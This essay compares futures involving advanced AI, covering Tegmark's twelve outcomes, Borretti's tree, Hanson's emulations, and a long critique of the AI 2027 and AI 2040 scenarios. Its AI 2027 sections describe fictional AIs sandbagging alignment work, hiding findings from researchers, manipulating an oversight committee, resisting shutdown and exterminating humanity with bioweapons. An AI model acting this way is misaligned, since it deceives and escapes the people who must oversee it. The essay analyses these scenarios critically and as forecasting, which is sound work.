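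The egalitarian utopia has no superintelligence. Tegmark takes this scenario from Marshall Brain's 2003 novel *Manna*, in which robots make whatever people want, nobody owns ideas, and everyone gets an income. Like the bracelet, computers linked to people's brains can freeze anyone who seems about to commit a crime. But somebody may eventually build a superintelligence. A gatekeeper would prevent this, if necessary by erasing researchers' memories, but it would not stop people from causing terrible suffering or wiping themselves out.

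A protector god would look after people as well, but it has to let some disasters happen so that nobody notices it. The enslaved god seems to offer both advanced technology and human control, but its owners would have to keep it locked up, and remain decent, for thousands of years. If it is conscious, they would also be imprisoning a conscious being. Tegmark considers a version without consciousness, but if it escaped and killed everyone, no one would be left in the universe to experience anything.

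The list is most useful for comparisons like these. A reader who dislikes the benevolent dictator can look at the protector god, which removes the visible policing but adds deception, and then at the gatekeeper, which leaves people to run almost everything. If one of these changes makes the reader more comfortable, that suggests what they disliked. They could not learn this by choosing between robot dominance and an enhanced humanity.

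### Too short to argue with

But most of the outcomes lack a reason to last. The libertarian utopia works only if superintelligences respect the property of people they no longer need. Ray Kurzweil has suggested that they will respect us for having created them. Tegmark answers that our genes created us, yet gratitude to them doesn't stop us from using birth control. It's a good answer, but it leaves no reason to expect his own utopia to last.

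The zookeeper scenario is even harder to assess. In Conn's summary, an all-powerful AI keeps some people around, and they "lament their fate". A critic would want to know why it keeps them and why something so powerful can't make them happier. Innovation Vista repeats a summary from the end of Tegmark's chapter that lists the zookeeper as a friendly AI, which makes the people's misery more puzzling.

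A longer list doesn't help. *60+ Possible Futures* gives most of its futures a few sentences, and two of them differ only in whether the AI that turns everyone into paperclips is conscious enough to enjoy the paperclips. Globaia's *How It Could Go* charts 26 futures by how much control people keep and how well they live, and notes that most involve surrendering control. That proportion reflects what sort of futures people have thought of, not what is likely, since anyone could change it by adding more dots.

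A few longer scenarios are easier to check. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) describe five scenarios year by year, each with more than one ending, whereas *AI 2027* tells a single dated story. They chose the five to differ in how fast AI improves and how many organisations control its development. In "The Plateau", progress levels off by late 2026 as developers run short of good data and investors lose interest. That part was wrong, since progress did not level off. Nobody could show "Reversion" to be wrong in this way, because it has no date and no first step.

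### The readers' poll

The Future of Life Institute put a survey online to go with the book, and anyone who came across it could vote for their favourite outcome. In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) charts the answers from the first 14,866 people. The survey also asked whether they wanted superintelligence at all, who should control it, and whether an AI helper should be conscious. The institute said it would keep updating the charts, so they were a running tally of votes.

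The 14,866 people who answered the institute's poll chose to take part, and a large group of volunteers can be just as unrepresentative as a small one. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of less than one percentage point, but that figure doesn't apply to volunteers. Readers of a book about superintelligence may be unusually excited or frightened by it. The poll can show what this group liked, and that some people were willing to vote for a particular outcome, but not how popular that outcome is with the public.

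A much smaller sample is better for that if the pollster chooses it properly. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a national survey of 2,000 American adults. According to Fortune (2025), 64 per cent agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. These figures also need some caution, since the institute released them alongside its open letter calling for a halt, and few people will say they support something described as "unregulated". They also concern policy for the next few years and don't show which of the twelve outcomes Americans would choose.

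The readers' poll would have had problems even with a perfect sample. The names bias the choice, because "utopia" sounds better than "1984" before anyone has read either description. Similar options also split the vote. Suppose 60 per cent of voters want people to stay in control, and they divide equally among the egalitarian utopia, the enslaved god, "1984" and reversion. Each gets 15 per cent, and the benevolent dictator could win with 20. Finally, anyone who votes for the enslaved god is choosing an AI that the description guarantees will stay locked up, though there is no such guarantee in the real world.

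The exercise is useful mainly to the person doing it. Tegmark asks readers to answer seven questions before they start the chapter, including whether people or machines should be in control, and to check afterwards whether their answers have changed.

### Questions in place of a list

Borretti (2026), in *Possible Futures*, arranges ten outcomes as a tree, so that a reader reaches each one by answering questions. Two outcomes can occur before anyone builds superintelligence. In one, somebody uses ordinary AI to cause a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, perhaps by accident. The other is an international agreement to stop, which Borretti names the "Butlerian Jihad" after the crusade against computers in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, and so indirectly after Samuel Butler. The rest of the tree works like this:

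- If AI never becomes superintelligent, the next question is whether it automates almost all jobs anyway. If it doesn't, most people remain employed and are fine. If it does, they become a "permanent underclass" that lives on welfare.
- If superintelligence arrives and people have failed to align it, either it kills them or it mostly leaves them alone and goes off to another star.
- If people align it with an impersonal set of values, it stops anyone from building a rival and becomes the only power in the world.
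- If it reliably does what its operator intends, the result depends on how many such systems there are. One produces a world state, a few concentrate power, and many lead to what Borretti calls "MAD World".

The tree is easier to argue with than a list because each outcome has a cause. Somebody who thinks the permanent underclass is unlikely has to say whether that is because they expect superintelligence, expect most jobs to survive, or reject the link between automation and poverty. They can also put a probability on each answer and multiply along the branch. For example, if there is an 80 per cent chance of superintelligence, an even chance of aligning it, and an even chance that an aligned system is obedient, the three branches with obedient machines have a combined probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20 per cent.

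But Borretti's tree can only distinguish futures that differ on its questions. Tegmark's benevolent dictator, protector god and gatekeeper would all reach the same outcome, a single AI with values of its own and no rival, while the enslaved god would be split among three. The egalitarian utopia has no superintelligence and robots do almost all the work, so it would be classed as the permanent underclass. Those two futures differ in who benefits from the robots, which none of the tree's questions cover, although Borretti says that economic reform might change the result.

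The tree also has no question about what happens to human bodies and minds. Enhancement and uploading could occur on several branches, but a reader could follow the tree from top to bottom without thinking of them.

### A world of copied minds

Hanson's book is almost entirely about uploading. An "em", or emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain that behaves as the person would. Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with Hanson, compares making an em to running an old program on a new computer. A programmer can make the new machine imitate the old one without understanding how the program works. Emulating a brain would require cheap computers, very detailed scans and good models of every type of brain cell. In 2016 Hanson thought all three would probably be ready within about a century.

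The book has no plot or characters. Hanson assumes that ems are cheap to make and applies ordinary economics, physics and social science to one part of their lives after another. He usually assumes competitive markets and little government regulation.

The economic argument starts with copying. Training a human accountant takes years and produces one accountant, while someone who has trained an em accountant can make a million more. Gizmodo quotes Hanson as saying that the wage for a job must then fall to the cost of the computer that runs an em, plus a share of the training cost and any extra needed to get at least two ems to compete for the work.

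Suppose the computer that runs an em accountant costs a dollar an hour, and training the em costs $100,000, or ten cents per copy for a million copies. While accountants earn five dollars an hour, anyone can make money by running another copy, so people will keep adding copies until the wage is little more than a dollar. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall this way once competing ems copied from about a thousand people are available, leaving pay within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Ems are therefore poor, but they don't go hungry or fall ill, and they spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds.

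The same change also leads to fast growth. A modern economy can build factories quickly but has to wait about twenty years for new workers. When factories can make workers too, the economy can grow as fast as factories can make more factories and computers. Hanson estimates that it would double every few weeks. Even doubling once a month would make it 4,096 times larger after a year. The ems' speed adds surprisingly little to this growth, because running one em a thousand times faster than a person takes about as much hardware as running a thousand ems at human speed.

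### Two thousand years in two

The typical em in Hanson's world nevertheless runs at 1,000 times human speed, and he expects the whole era to last only a year or two. At that speed, an em would experience 2,000 years in two calendar years, or nearly three years in a single day. Hanson told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that an em's useful career might last a subjective century, which would take about five calendar weeks. A two-year era would have room for twenty such careers in a row.

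Growth would not seem explosive to these ems. If the economy doubles every calendar month, they experience 83 subjective years between doublings, so it grows by less than 1 per cent per subjective year, compared with about 3 per cent a year for our economy.

Hanson concludes that most ems would crowd into a few dense, hot cities, because their speed makes communication delays feel longer. A signal travelling at the speed of light takes 0.1 milliseconds to cover 15 kilometres and come back. To an em running a thousand times faster than a human, that feels like a tenth of a second, which is roughly the limit for a natural conversation.

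Ordinary people can't earn wages, but at first those who own land, shares or computers get rich very fast. Hanson compares them to pensioners, whom we rarely kill or rob. The comparison is less reassuring because ems run at 1,000 times human speed. For people's property to be safe for two years, the ems have to respect it for what to them is 2,000 years, and few land titles have lasted that long.

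### Robots or people

The book's subtitle refers to a time "when robots rule the Earth", and the ems fit that description. They are machines that do nearly every job, and human beings no longer matter much to the economy. But the ems are also radically enhanced people. They remember human childhoods, fall in love and sing together, and some of them think a thousand times faster than anyone alive. The same story describes some of humanity enhancing itself if a copy of a person is still a person, and machines replacing us if it isn't.

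Most ems would be copies of the few hundred or thousand most productive people. Everyone else would have no em, or one that nobody wanted to hire. Most working ems would also be "spurs", copies that finish a task in a few hours and then end or retire. Hanson thinks ems would see a spur's end as choosing not to remember part of their lives, rather than as death.

Hanson adds that most ems would find their lives good. That may be true, but it is weak evidence that the world is good, because employers would keep copying only the people who enjoyed working twelve hours a day. This selection would produce a contented population even if an unselected person could not bear to live there.

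### The critics and the wrong kind of AI

A reviewer for Econlib (2016), who says he was thrilled that Hanson had published a book, granted the technology but found that Hanson's reasoning from it "simply isn't very rigorous". Parts of the book do seem to lack rigor. Hanson predicts that the em era will last a year or two by extending a trend from three earlier eras (foraging, farming and industry), but a trend with three points could continue in many ways. He also expects ems to be religious and married because such people are more productive today, but the reasons for that might disappear when people can copy themselves.

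Others objected to the amount of detail. *Book Review*, from the blog Slate Star Codex, notes that Hanson spends two pages on the swear words of the future. Hanson's stated confidence was modest despite this detail. He expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30 per cent of future situations if his main assumptions held, and in at least 10 per cent overall. *The Age of Em* (2016), a review on the Bayesian Investor blog, calls the book too conservative to deal with the stranger minds that might come later.

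Hanson's assumption about timing has fared worst. He expected other kinds of AI to be "less than halfway" to human abilities when ems arrived, so employers would have a great demand for ems. But companies have trained AI on enormous amounts of data, and it already does a good deal of skilled work, while nobody has emulated a human brain. Tegmark reported in 2017 that most researchers expected something like this. He compared it to flight. Engineers built aeroplanes more than a century before they managed a good mechanical bird, and by then airlines didn't need one. If AI eventually invents uploading, there may be no jobs left for ems.

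Most of Hanson's sociology does not carry over to trained AI. Trained AI has had no human childhood, and there is no reason to expect it to marry, take up religion or retire after a century. But his argument about wages still applies, because it depends only on workers being cheap to copy, and software is at least as easy to copy as an em. For any job that AI can do as well as a person, competition should push the wage towards the cost of running the AI. An em would be paid that wage, whereas a trained AI's earnings go to its owner. Hanson advised people who hoped to get through the age of em to own something besides their ability to work, and that advice applies equally well in a world of trained AI.

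## A forecast written as a story: AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has a plot, unlike Hanson's world, and dates, unlike Tegmark's twelve outcomes. It follows a fictional American AI company from mid-2025 to a vote in October 2027, then splits into two endings. In one, machines kill almost everybody in 2030. In the other, poverty disappears and people settle the solar system, while a committee of ten to twenty people controls the machines that make this possible. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. The five writers meant the scenario as a forecast, not a recommendation.

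### From vignettes to a forecast

The method goes back to 2021, when the research group AI Impacts ran two small workshops for writing vignettes, short fictional scenes or histories that make one possibility concrete. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) describes a procedure in which someone drafts a story, asks others what is unrealistic about it, revises it, and repeats this until the complaints subside. The main purpose was to check that abstract views about AI could be turned into at least one plausible, concrete story. Anyone who thinks that AI could cause extinction, or that some proposal would keep people safe, should be able to describe how that would happen.

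If no version survives criticism, that is a reason to doubt the view. A version that does survive is much weaker evidence for the view, because a story can be free of obvious mistakes and still be very unlikely. AI Impacts also had no systematic way of choosing which stories to write, so its collection doesn't show which kinds of future are common.

Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" for one of these workshops in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He predicted that language models would write out their reasoning before answering, and that developers would get better answers by using more computing power on each one. He also predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs that cost $100 million. Kokotajlo and his colleagues concede that he "got many things wrong", but they list only the successes, so readers can't work out his success rate. Still, the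 successes are specific enough that luck alone is unlikely to explain them.

*AI 2027* took more than a year to write. Its writers described the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and repeated this until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again, and did this several times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and got comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

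Writing a forecast one step at a time can make it too uneventful, as the co-author Eli Lifland explained in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). If every month has a 3 per cent chance of some wild event, the most likely version of each month has none, so a story made of the most likely months has none either. Yet over three years the chance of at least one is about two in three. Lifland thinks the team should probably have included more wild events, although critics would then have pointed out how unlikely each one was.

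### The story up to the vote

The fictional company OpenBrain represents whichever American company is ahead. Its American rivals are three to nine months behind, and its main Chinese competitor is DeepCent, which is also fictional. OpenBrain focuses on AI that speeds up AI research, so each model helps build the next one faster.

| Model | Date in the story | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with people alone | Alignment |
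|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | 1.5 times | Often flatters researchers |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 times | Mostly aligned |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 times, rising to 10 by June | Misaligned, but not plotting |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | About 50 times | Works against the company |

Agent-3 fully automates coding. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed. Research goes only four times faster because researchers still have to wait for experiments, which need computers. With Agent-4, the company makes about a year of progress every week.

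Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. The theft keeps DeepCent close behind, so whenever somebody at OpenBrain suggests slowing down, others can argue that China would take the lead.

Agent-3 also reasons in a form that people can't read. Earlier models reasoned in written English, but Agent-3 passes long lists of numbers back to itself, which could carry more than a thousand times as much information.

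The misalignment in AI 2027 comes from training. OpenBrain has written down goals and principles for its models, but it mostly rewards them for succeeding at difficult tasks. It also rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of subjects nobody can tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest. Havens's robot cook had the same problem, since its owners' behaviour fitted more than one goal. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue its research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare it to a chief executive who wants profits and sees regulations as an annoyance. Agent-4's goals are a guess, and Lifland recalled giving that particular set a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

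The evidence against Agent-4 is suggestive but inconclusive. When researchers add random noise to its workings, it gets better at some alignment research, as if it had been putting effort into doing the work badly. Tools for detecting what it is thinking about keep picking up deception and takeover, but they also give false alarms. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times. The government sets up an Oversight Committee with the company, and the committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

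### The race ending

The committee votes 6–4 to carry on. OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little, and the warning signs disappear because Agent-4 becomes more careful. Agent-4's main job is to design its successor, Agent-5, and it gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

Agent-5 could perhaps seize power at once, but people might still manage to switch it off. So it gives officials the best advice they have ever had, and it learns from the company's messages what would reassure or alarm the committee. People are very optimistic during the holidays in December 2027, though this is probably the last month in which they could have kept control of their future. Until 2030, this ending is close to what Butler's professor feared in *Erewhon*, that people would fall into bondage to machines without noticing.

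In 2028 the American and Chinese AIs each convince their own country's military that the other country is building terrible weapons. Both governments let AI run new industrial zones, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the two countries make peace and replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. It is supposed to want both nations to flourish, but it is really a compromise between the two misaligned AIs. Consensus-1 waits before it acts because waiting makes it more certain to win. Meanwhile, most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and people live on a luxurious basic income.

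By mid-2030 the robot economy can only keep growing by expanding into areas that humans control. Consensus-1 spreads a dozen biological weapons through major cities, lets them infect almost everyone unnoticed, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". A footnote jokes that this arguably means only a few people have died. Like Hanson's ems, the joke raises the question of whether a copy of a person is still that person. Consensus-1 also engineers humanlike creatures, as different from humans as corgis are from wolves, that sit in imitation offices all day and approve of everything it does.

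### The slowdown ending

If two members change their minds, the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 have been using to coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies about Agent-4's research. The copies contradict one another. The researchers conclude that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to understand the inner workings of AI systems, and has hidden this so that it can make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain shuts it down.

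The next model, Safer-1, has to think in English, and its trainers avoid rewarding it for making those thoughts look nice. It is still misaligned, but people would notice any serious plotting. It is also less capable than Agent-4, speeding up research 20 times rather than 70. The team tries many training methods and reads Safer-1's reasoning to see which goals each method produces. By January 2028 the team has Safer-2, which is aligned and still has readable reasoning, and from then on each model helps to oversee the next. Safer-4 follows in April and is superintelligent. By then AIs are writing most of the safety tests, and the researchers have no time to check whether they have missed something.

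The President has meanwhile shut down the AI projects of five other American companies, with their leaders' agreement, and had them sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's total rises from 20 to 50 per cent. China does not slow down, and its AI is misaligned. In July 2028 that AI secretly offers to betray China in return for some of the resources in space, and Safer-4 accepts and tells the White House. Both countries start replacing their chips with ones that can run only an AI built to enforce the deal.

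Over the next two years robots become commonplace, and people get cures for many diseases and a generous basic income. Everyone has a superintelligent adviser on their phone, which tries to answer honestly except on certain topics. The government has a superintelligent surveillance system, which mostly confines itself to real crime. In 2030 China's AI sabotages the Chinese government's attempt to suppress protests, a bloodless coup leads to elections, and a world government forms that is called the United Nations but is obviously controlled by the United States.

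### What the endings take for granted

Both endings depend on somebody solving alignment very quickly. In the slowdown ending, people do it in about three months, once they can read an AI's thoughts. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this technically optimistic. In the race ending, people fail, but Agent-4 makes Agent-5 loyal to itself within weeks. That is a large assumption, even though Agent-4 has 300,000 copies working at sixty times human speed. If Agent-4 also failed, the result might be several AIs with conflicting goals instead of a single ruler.

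AI 2027 also assumes that whoever controls the most capable AI will control nearly everything else, and that a lead of a few months can be enough. In the race ending, Consensus-1 gets all the power. In the slowdown ending, it goes to the Oversight Committee, made up of five to ten technology executives and as many government officials, including the President. Some members fantasize about taking over the world. The members restrain one another by requiring the full committee to approve any change to the AI's principles and by letting every member read what the others ask the AI.

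According to an appendix on who rules the future, this arrangement can't last. Either the committee gives up its power, perhaps to Congress at first, or it uses AI to subvert democracy and stays in charge indefinitely. Kokotajlo and colleagues find both outcomes plausible. The hopeful ending may therefore lead to something like Tegmark's Omega Team, with a few people secretly ruling everybody through an obedient machine.

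In both endings, AI copies in government manage the loss of jobs "so adroitly that people are happy to be replaced". AI 2027 uses almost the same paragraph each time, changing the name of the AI. This repetition is one of the best things in the scenario because it shows that people could not judge from everyday life whether the AIs were kind. A visitor in early 2030 would find new cures and a basic income in both worlds, and would have great difficulty working out which one was about to end.

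Kokotajlo and colleagues don't endorse the slowdown ending as a plan. Lifland told AXRP that they tried for a while to write a version in which people had much longer to solve alignment, but they couldn't make the international politics believable. (They later attempted this in another scenario, AI 2040.) They kept the slowdown ending, which depends on luck, partly because a single ending would have made them look more certain of disaster than they were.

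### Marking the forecast

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with what had happened in 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published by their employer, the AI Futures Project, found that progress on the measurable predictions was roughly 65 per cent as fast as forecast. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, though some of these were easy to get right.

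| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's margin over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The coding score is the clearest miss. It started at 72 per cent, so it rose by 2.5 points instead of 13.

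To get the overall figure, the graders gave each measurable prediction a speed. A speed of 1 meant that events were keeping to the forecast's schedule, and 0.5 meant that they were moving half as fast. The graders grouped the predictions into categories, took the mean or median of each, and averaged across the categories, which gave between 58 and 66 per cent of the forecast speed. Without the grouping, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent.

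The difference arises because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. Suppose those seven form one category and have a speed of 1, while the other eight fall into four categories of two and have a speed of 0.5. The average over predictions is then (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ 15, or 73 per cent, and the average over categories is (1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5, or 60 per cent. The graders preferred to average by category because their main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power. That is sensible, but different categories would give a different answer.

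In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that speed, the same change would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. The graders also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future. Allowing for this, they estimated that the change would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

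An independent tracker of 53 predictions gives a more favourable picture. In 2026 it listed 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and only four as behind. The other 22 were still emerging or not yet testable. Most predictions about capabilities were running late, while some about security and government had come true early.

Forecasters at the company FutureSearch had worked on the original timeline forecast and expected slower progress than Kokotajlo did. Their *AI 2027 Update* (2026) notes something similar. In the story, OpenBrain's model becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. In April 2026 Anthropic reported the same about Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious security flaws. Anthropic restricted the model to about 40 organisations, much as OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself.

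Other parallels are looser. In the scenario, officials push people who care about AI safety out of OpenBrain. FutureSearch compares this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which a judge blocked. This comparison matches a few employees with an entire company, and a standard that loose would produce many parallels in any long story. FutureSearch called the overall resemblance unnerving, but it moved its own forecast for a superhuman coder only one year earlier, from 2032 to 2031.

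The latest available grading, an August 2026 update from AI Futures Project, put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. The graders had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 coding score, so this figure doesn't quite show that progress had sped up. They counted the section on the middle of 2026, "China Wakes Up", as more of a miss. In the story, China's government merges its AI companies' research and directs most new chips to one enormous site, and the graders thought they would have heard if anything like this had happened. AI 2027's biggest error was its prediction of how many Americans would tell pollsters that AI was a major problem.

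These grades don't help much in judging the endings. The two endings share the same history until the vote in October 2027, so even a perfect score up to that day would support extinction and prosperity equally. The graded predictions are mostly about how fast AI improves and how much money it makes, not about whether an AI that can do research will want what Agent-4 wants or whether people could correct it in three months.

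### Are the models behind the dates any good?

Most critics have focused on the dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues supported theirs with data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of coding tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. This length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the doublings kept getting faster, by March 2027 AI would be able to do tasks that take people years.

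The result is extremely sensitive to how much faster the doublings get. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months. If each takes only 5 per cent less time, they fit into 80 months. Yet after three doublings, or nearly a year, the two curves are less than three weeks apart. It would be hard to tell from that year's data which curve progress was following, although one reaches infinity more than three years sooner.

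The original graph also mistakenly showed a curve that the model had not produced, and the writers replaced it in December 2025. METR's measurements have advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a typical curve from the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the original curve. A separate revision in July 2025 had already pushed back the model's median date by a year and a half.

The writers replied in part that the story never depended much on the model. Lifland explained that the story's dates came from Kokotajlo's view when they began writing. Moving everything to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, so they made few changes when the calculations came in later. Mistakes in the model therefore matter less to the story, but the appendices also give the dates less support than a reader might assume.

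By August 2026 the group agreed that METR's measure had "huge weaknesses" for this purpose, because nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace programmers. The group added two other methods, one based on company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. The milestone is an "automated coder", AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

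In Kokotajlo's middle estimates for the speed-up method, AI currently makes programmers twice as fast, the speed-up's excess over 1 doubles every five months, and an automated coder requires a speed-up of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. But the present speed-up is uncertain. A METR study found as little as 1.04, which METR itself thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff estimated 4. Starting at 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and starting at 4 moves it to autumn 2027.

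The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. It is only a modest reason, because the same people chose the inputs to all three and say they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland still pushes the model's dates later to allow for unknown mistakes. He also did this in 2025, when the model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder and he said 2030. He now thinks his own date looks better.

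### The most likely year

The writers thought 2027 was the most likely single year for superhuman AI to arrive. Their median estimates, the years by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, were later, ranging from 2028 to 2035 according to the scenario's *Footnotes*. Many readers took the title to mean that the writers expected it in 2027.

The most likely year and the median year can easily differ. A forecaster might give an event a 5 per cent chance of happening in 2026, 15 per cent in 2027, 13 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029 and 8 per cent in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the total doesn't pass one-half until 2030, and there is an 80 per cent chance that the event won't have happened by the end of 2027.

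The writers had explained this in a footnote from the beginning, but they had put the year in the title, and few people who hear about a forecast read its footnotes. In November 2025 they moved the explanation to the foreword.

Their forecasts have also moved in both directions. During 2025, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved later, to late 2029. It then moved earlier, to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the August update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in that update, gave a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030. These dates now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down.

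### An attacker with no opponent

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised the race ending rather than the scenario's dates. He argued that in this ending the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are today. This clashes with the scenario's own technology forecasts, in which people can cure cancer and ageing and upload their minds by 2029.

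Buterin's main example is the biological attack. Better ventilation and ultraviolet lamps might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, instant tests for infection by three, and a simple boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together they might cut it by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. If each infected person would otherwise infect 18 others, they would now infect one, and any further improvement would make the outbreak shrink. Sensors that look for unfamiliar viruses would make it hard to infect the whole world in secret. Buterin reasons that if AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-best AI can install lamps and filters.

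The defence doesn't have to be perfect, because an AI that already has a comfortable position may not risk an attack that could partly fail. But Buterin concedes that these measures wouldn't stop mosquito-sized killer drones. He also concedes that they would work only if local authorities control their own security and don't answer to the leading AI, the AI can't hack every defence at once, and it doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

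In the race ending, none of the three is true by 2030. Consensus-1 has replaced both countries' leading AIs, governments and media do what it wants, and most people trust it, so Lifland calls the outcome "overdetermined". The writers had to pick some weapon and chose a biological one, but the choice hardly matters once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything.

That is a good answer about 2030, but it leaves the disagreement about 2027 and 2028 unresolved, when other AIs might still have been strong enough to resist. Buterin wants to keep resistance possible by spreading defensive technology widely. He worries that building one dominant AI, even with good intentions, removes the means of resisting it if it turns out to be misaligned. This worry also counts against the slowdown ending, because the President closes down OpenBrain's American rivals to win.

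It also makes the number of competitors important, and the scenario has already proved wrong about how close they are. OpenBrain leads by three to nine months in the story, but the real leading company is at most two months ahead. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore tells a variant in which two other companies are only a month behind OpenBrain, so the story also has a second-best and a third-best AI.

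## A plan tested as a story: AI 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a story about a much longer slowdown in which the United States and China delay superintelligence for ten years. Thomas Larsen led the work on it, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the five other authors. In its announcement, also titled *AI 2040*, the group calls the proposal, Plan A, "the least bad plan we currently know of".

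Unlike AI 2027, AI 2040 is mainly a recommendation, and its writers say that it isn't their best guess about the future. They want governments to adopt the plan, and they predict what would happen if governments did. Scott Alexander, who rewrote some sections, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good decisions in the story because the writers decided it would, while other countries pursue their own interests and cheat if it benefits them.

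A critic can therefore reject either the plan or the story and keep the other. The deal could still work even if no president would propose it, and it could still be a good idea if the economy grew more slowly than in the story.

### The deal

Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, goes through the story year by year. By 2028 the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget, and AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election. In 2029 the president proposes a deal to end the race. China accepts because its leaders are worried about unemployment, unrest, rogue AI and what America might do if it won the race. Alexander adds that China is losing, so an enforced tie would be an improvement.

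Neither government trusts the other, so the deal relies on keeping track of AI hardware. Training a leading AI model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which come from a handful of factories and fill data centres too big to hide. Chip makers and data centre owners publish their large sales and purchases, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training stops. Companies can keep running their existing models, but inspectors install devices to check that nobody is using the machines for training. By the end of the year each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of its AI computing power, and most of the world has joined the deal.

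Research starts again in 2030 under four principles, which Kokotajlo explained in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Countries slow down whenever they need more time to be confident about safety. Companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models, though customers' conversations stay private. Access to AI spreads widely, so that no company or country has a monopoly. Finally, people must be able to undo the progress if the deal collapses.

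Publishing the research lets outsiders spot dangerous training methods and makes it hard for a company to give its models secret loyalties. It also lets dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. Published ideas can't be taken back, so regulators try to keep progress reversible by getting most of it from bigger data centres, which people can switch off, instead of from better algorithms.

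AI 2040 calls its last safeguard "mutually assured compute destruction". China puts its new data centres in Canada and America puts its own in Mongolia, where the rival's forces can easily reach them. If the deal collapses, each country can destroy its own chips before the other seizes them.

In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the countries stop making it more capable. They keep these AIs in guarded data centres, with connections so slow that smuggling a model out would take decades, and have AIs from other companies watch them. The AIs work on alignment, and by 2040 regulators trust the results enough to let development continue towards superintelligence, which would have arrived in about 2030 without the deal.

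### Life during the slowdown

The economy grows very fast even during the slowdown. Hamamoto, who reread the scenario in October, reports that the American economy grows by about 50 per cent in 2032 and that the employment rate falls from 52 per cent in 2033 to 17 per cent in 2038. Rodriguez and Cox report growth of about 85 per cent in 2032–33, with only 8 per cent of Americans still in jobs by 2036–37. The writers have revised the scenario since July, and the employment figures may measure different things, but in both accounts most adults end up without paid work. According to a footnote that a reader quoted under the AI Futures Project announcement, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70 per cent a year.

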